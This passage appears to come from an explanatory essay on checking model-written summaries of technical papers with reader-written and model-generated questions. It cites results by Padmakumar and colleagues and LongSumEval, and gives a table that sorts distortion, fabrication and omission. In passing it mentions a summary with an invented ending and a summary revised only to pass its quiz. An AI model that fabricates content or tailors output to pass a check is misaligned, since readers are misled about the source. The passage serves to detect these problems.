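A model asked for the key information in the paper might leave out the last two, because the paper doesn't discuss them. The order matters because a summary can influence what its reader asks. Someone who has read "found 45 of 50 bugs" is likely to ask about the other five and less likely to ask about clean files.

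Scialom and colleagues make a similar point about purpose using a contract, from which the buyer and the seller would want different information. A general quiz written by a model can't cover what each of them needs. If the reader writes the quiz, it also matters less that a summary revised to pass it may answer only those questions, since those are the answers the reader wants.

A reader's list has gaps too. If the programmers don't think to ask about false alarms, a model given the results section may still generate a question about them. It makes sense to use both lists and keep their scores separate. Questions that are useful for many papers can become fields on a form.

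Readers can also give the summarizer a general purpose and hold back their specific questions to check the summary. Padmakumar and colleagues tested something similar, giving their system reader interests invented by GPT-4o but not the questions. When the system selected key points for relevance to the interest as well as variety, the share of relevant questions answered correctly rose from 66% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 67% to 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The texts were news rather than technical work, and real readers' interests might be less tidy than the invented ones.

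Each question works best if a model, or the reader, puts it to both the summary and the paper:

| | The paper answers it | The paper doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| **The summary answers it** | Compare the answers for distortion | Fabrication |
| **The summary doesn't answer it** | Omission | The paper doesn't report it |

For the summary with the invented ending, the question about false alarms falls in the bottom left, and the questions about other detectors and the outside server fall in the bottom right. The programmers then know that a better summary would answer the first question and that they must look beyond the paper for the other two. A "no answer" still needs checking, because when people reviewed the cases in which LongSumEval's model found no answer, the information was there in one case out of eight.
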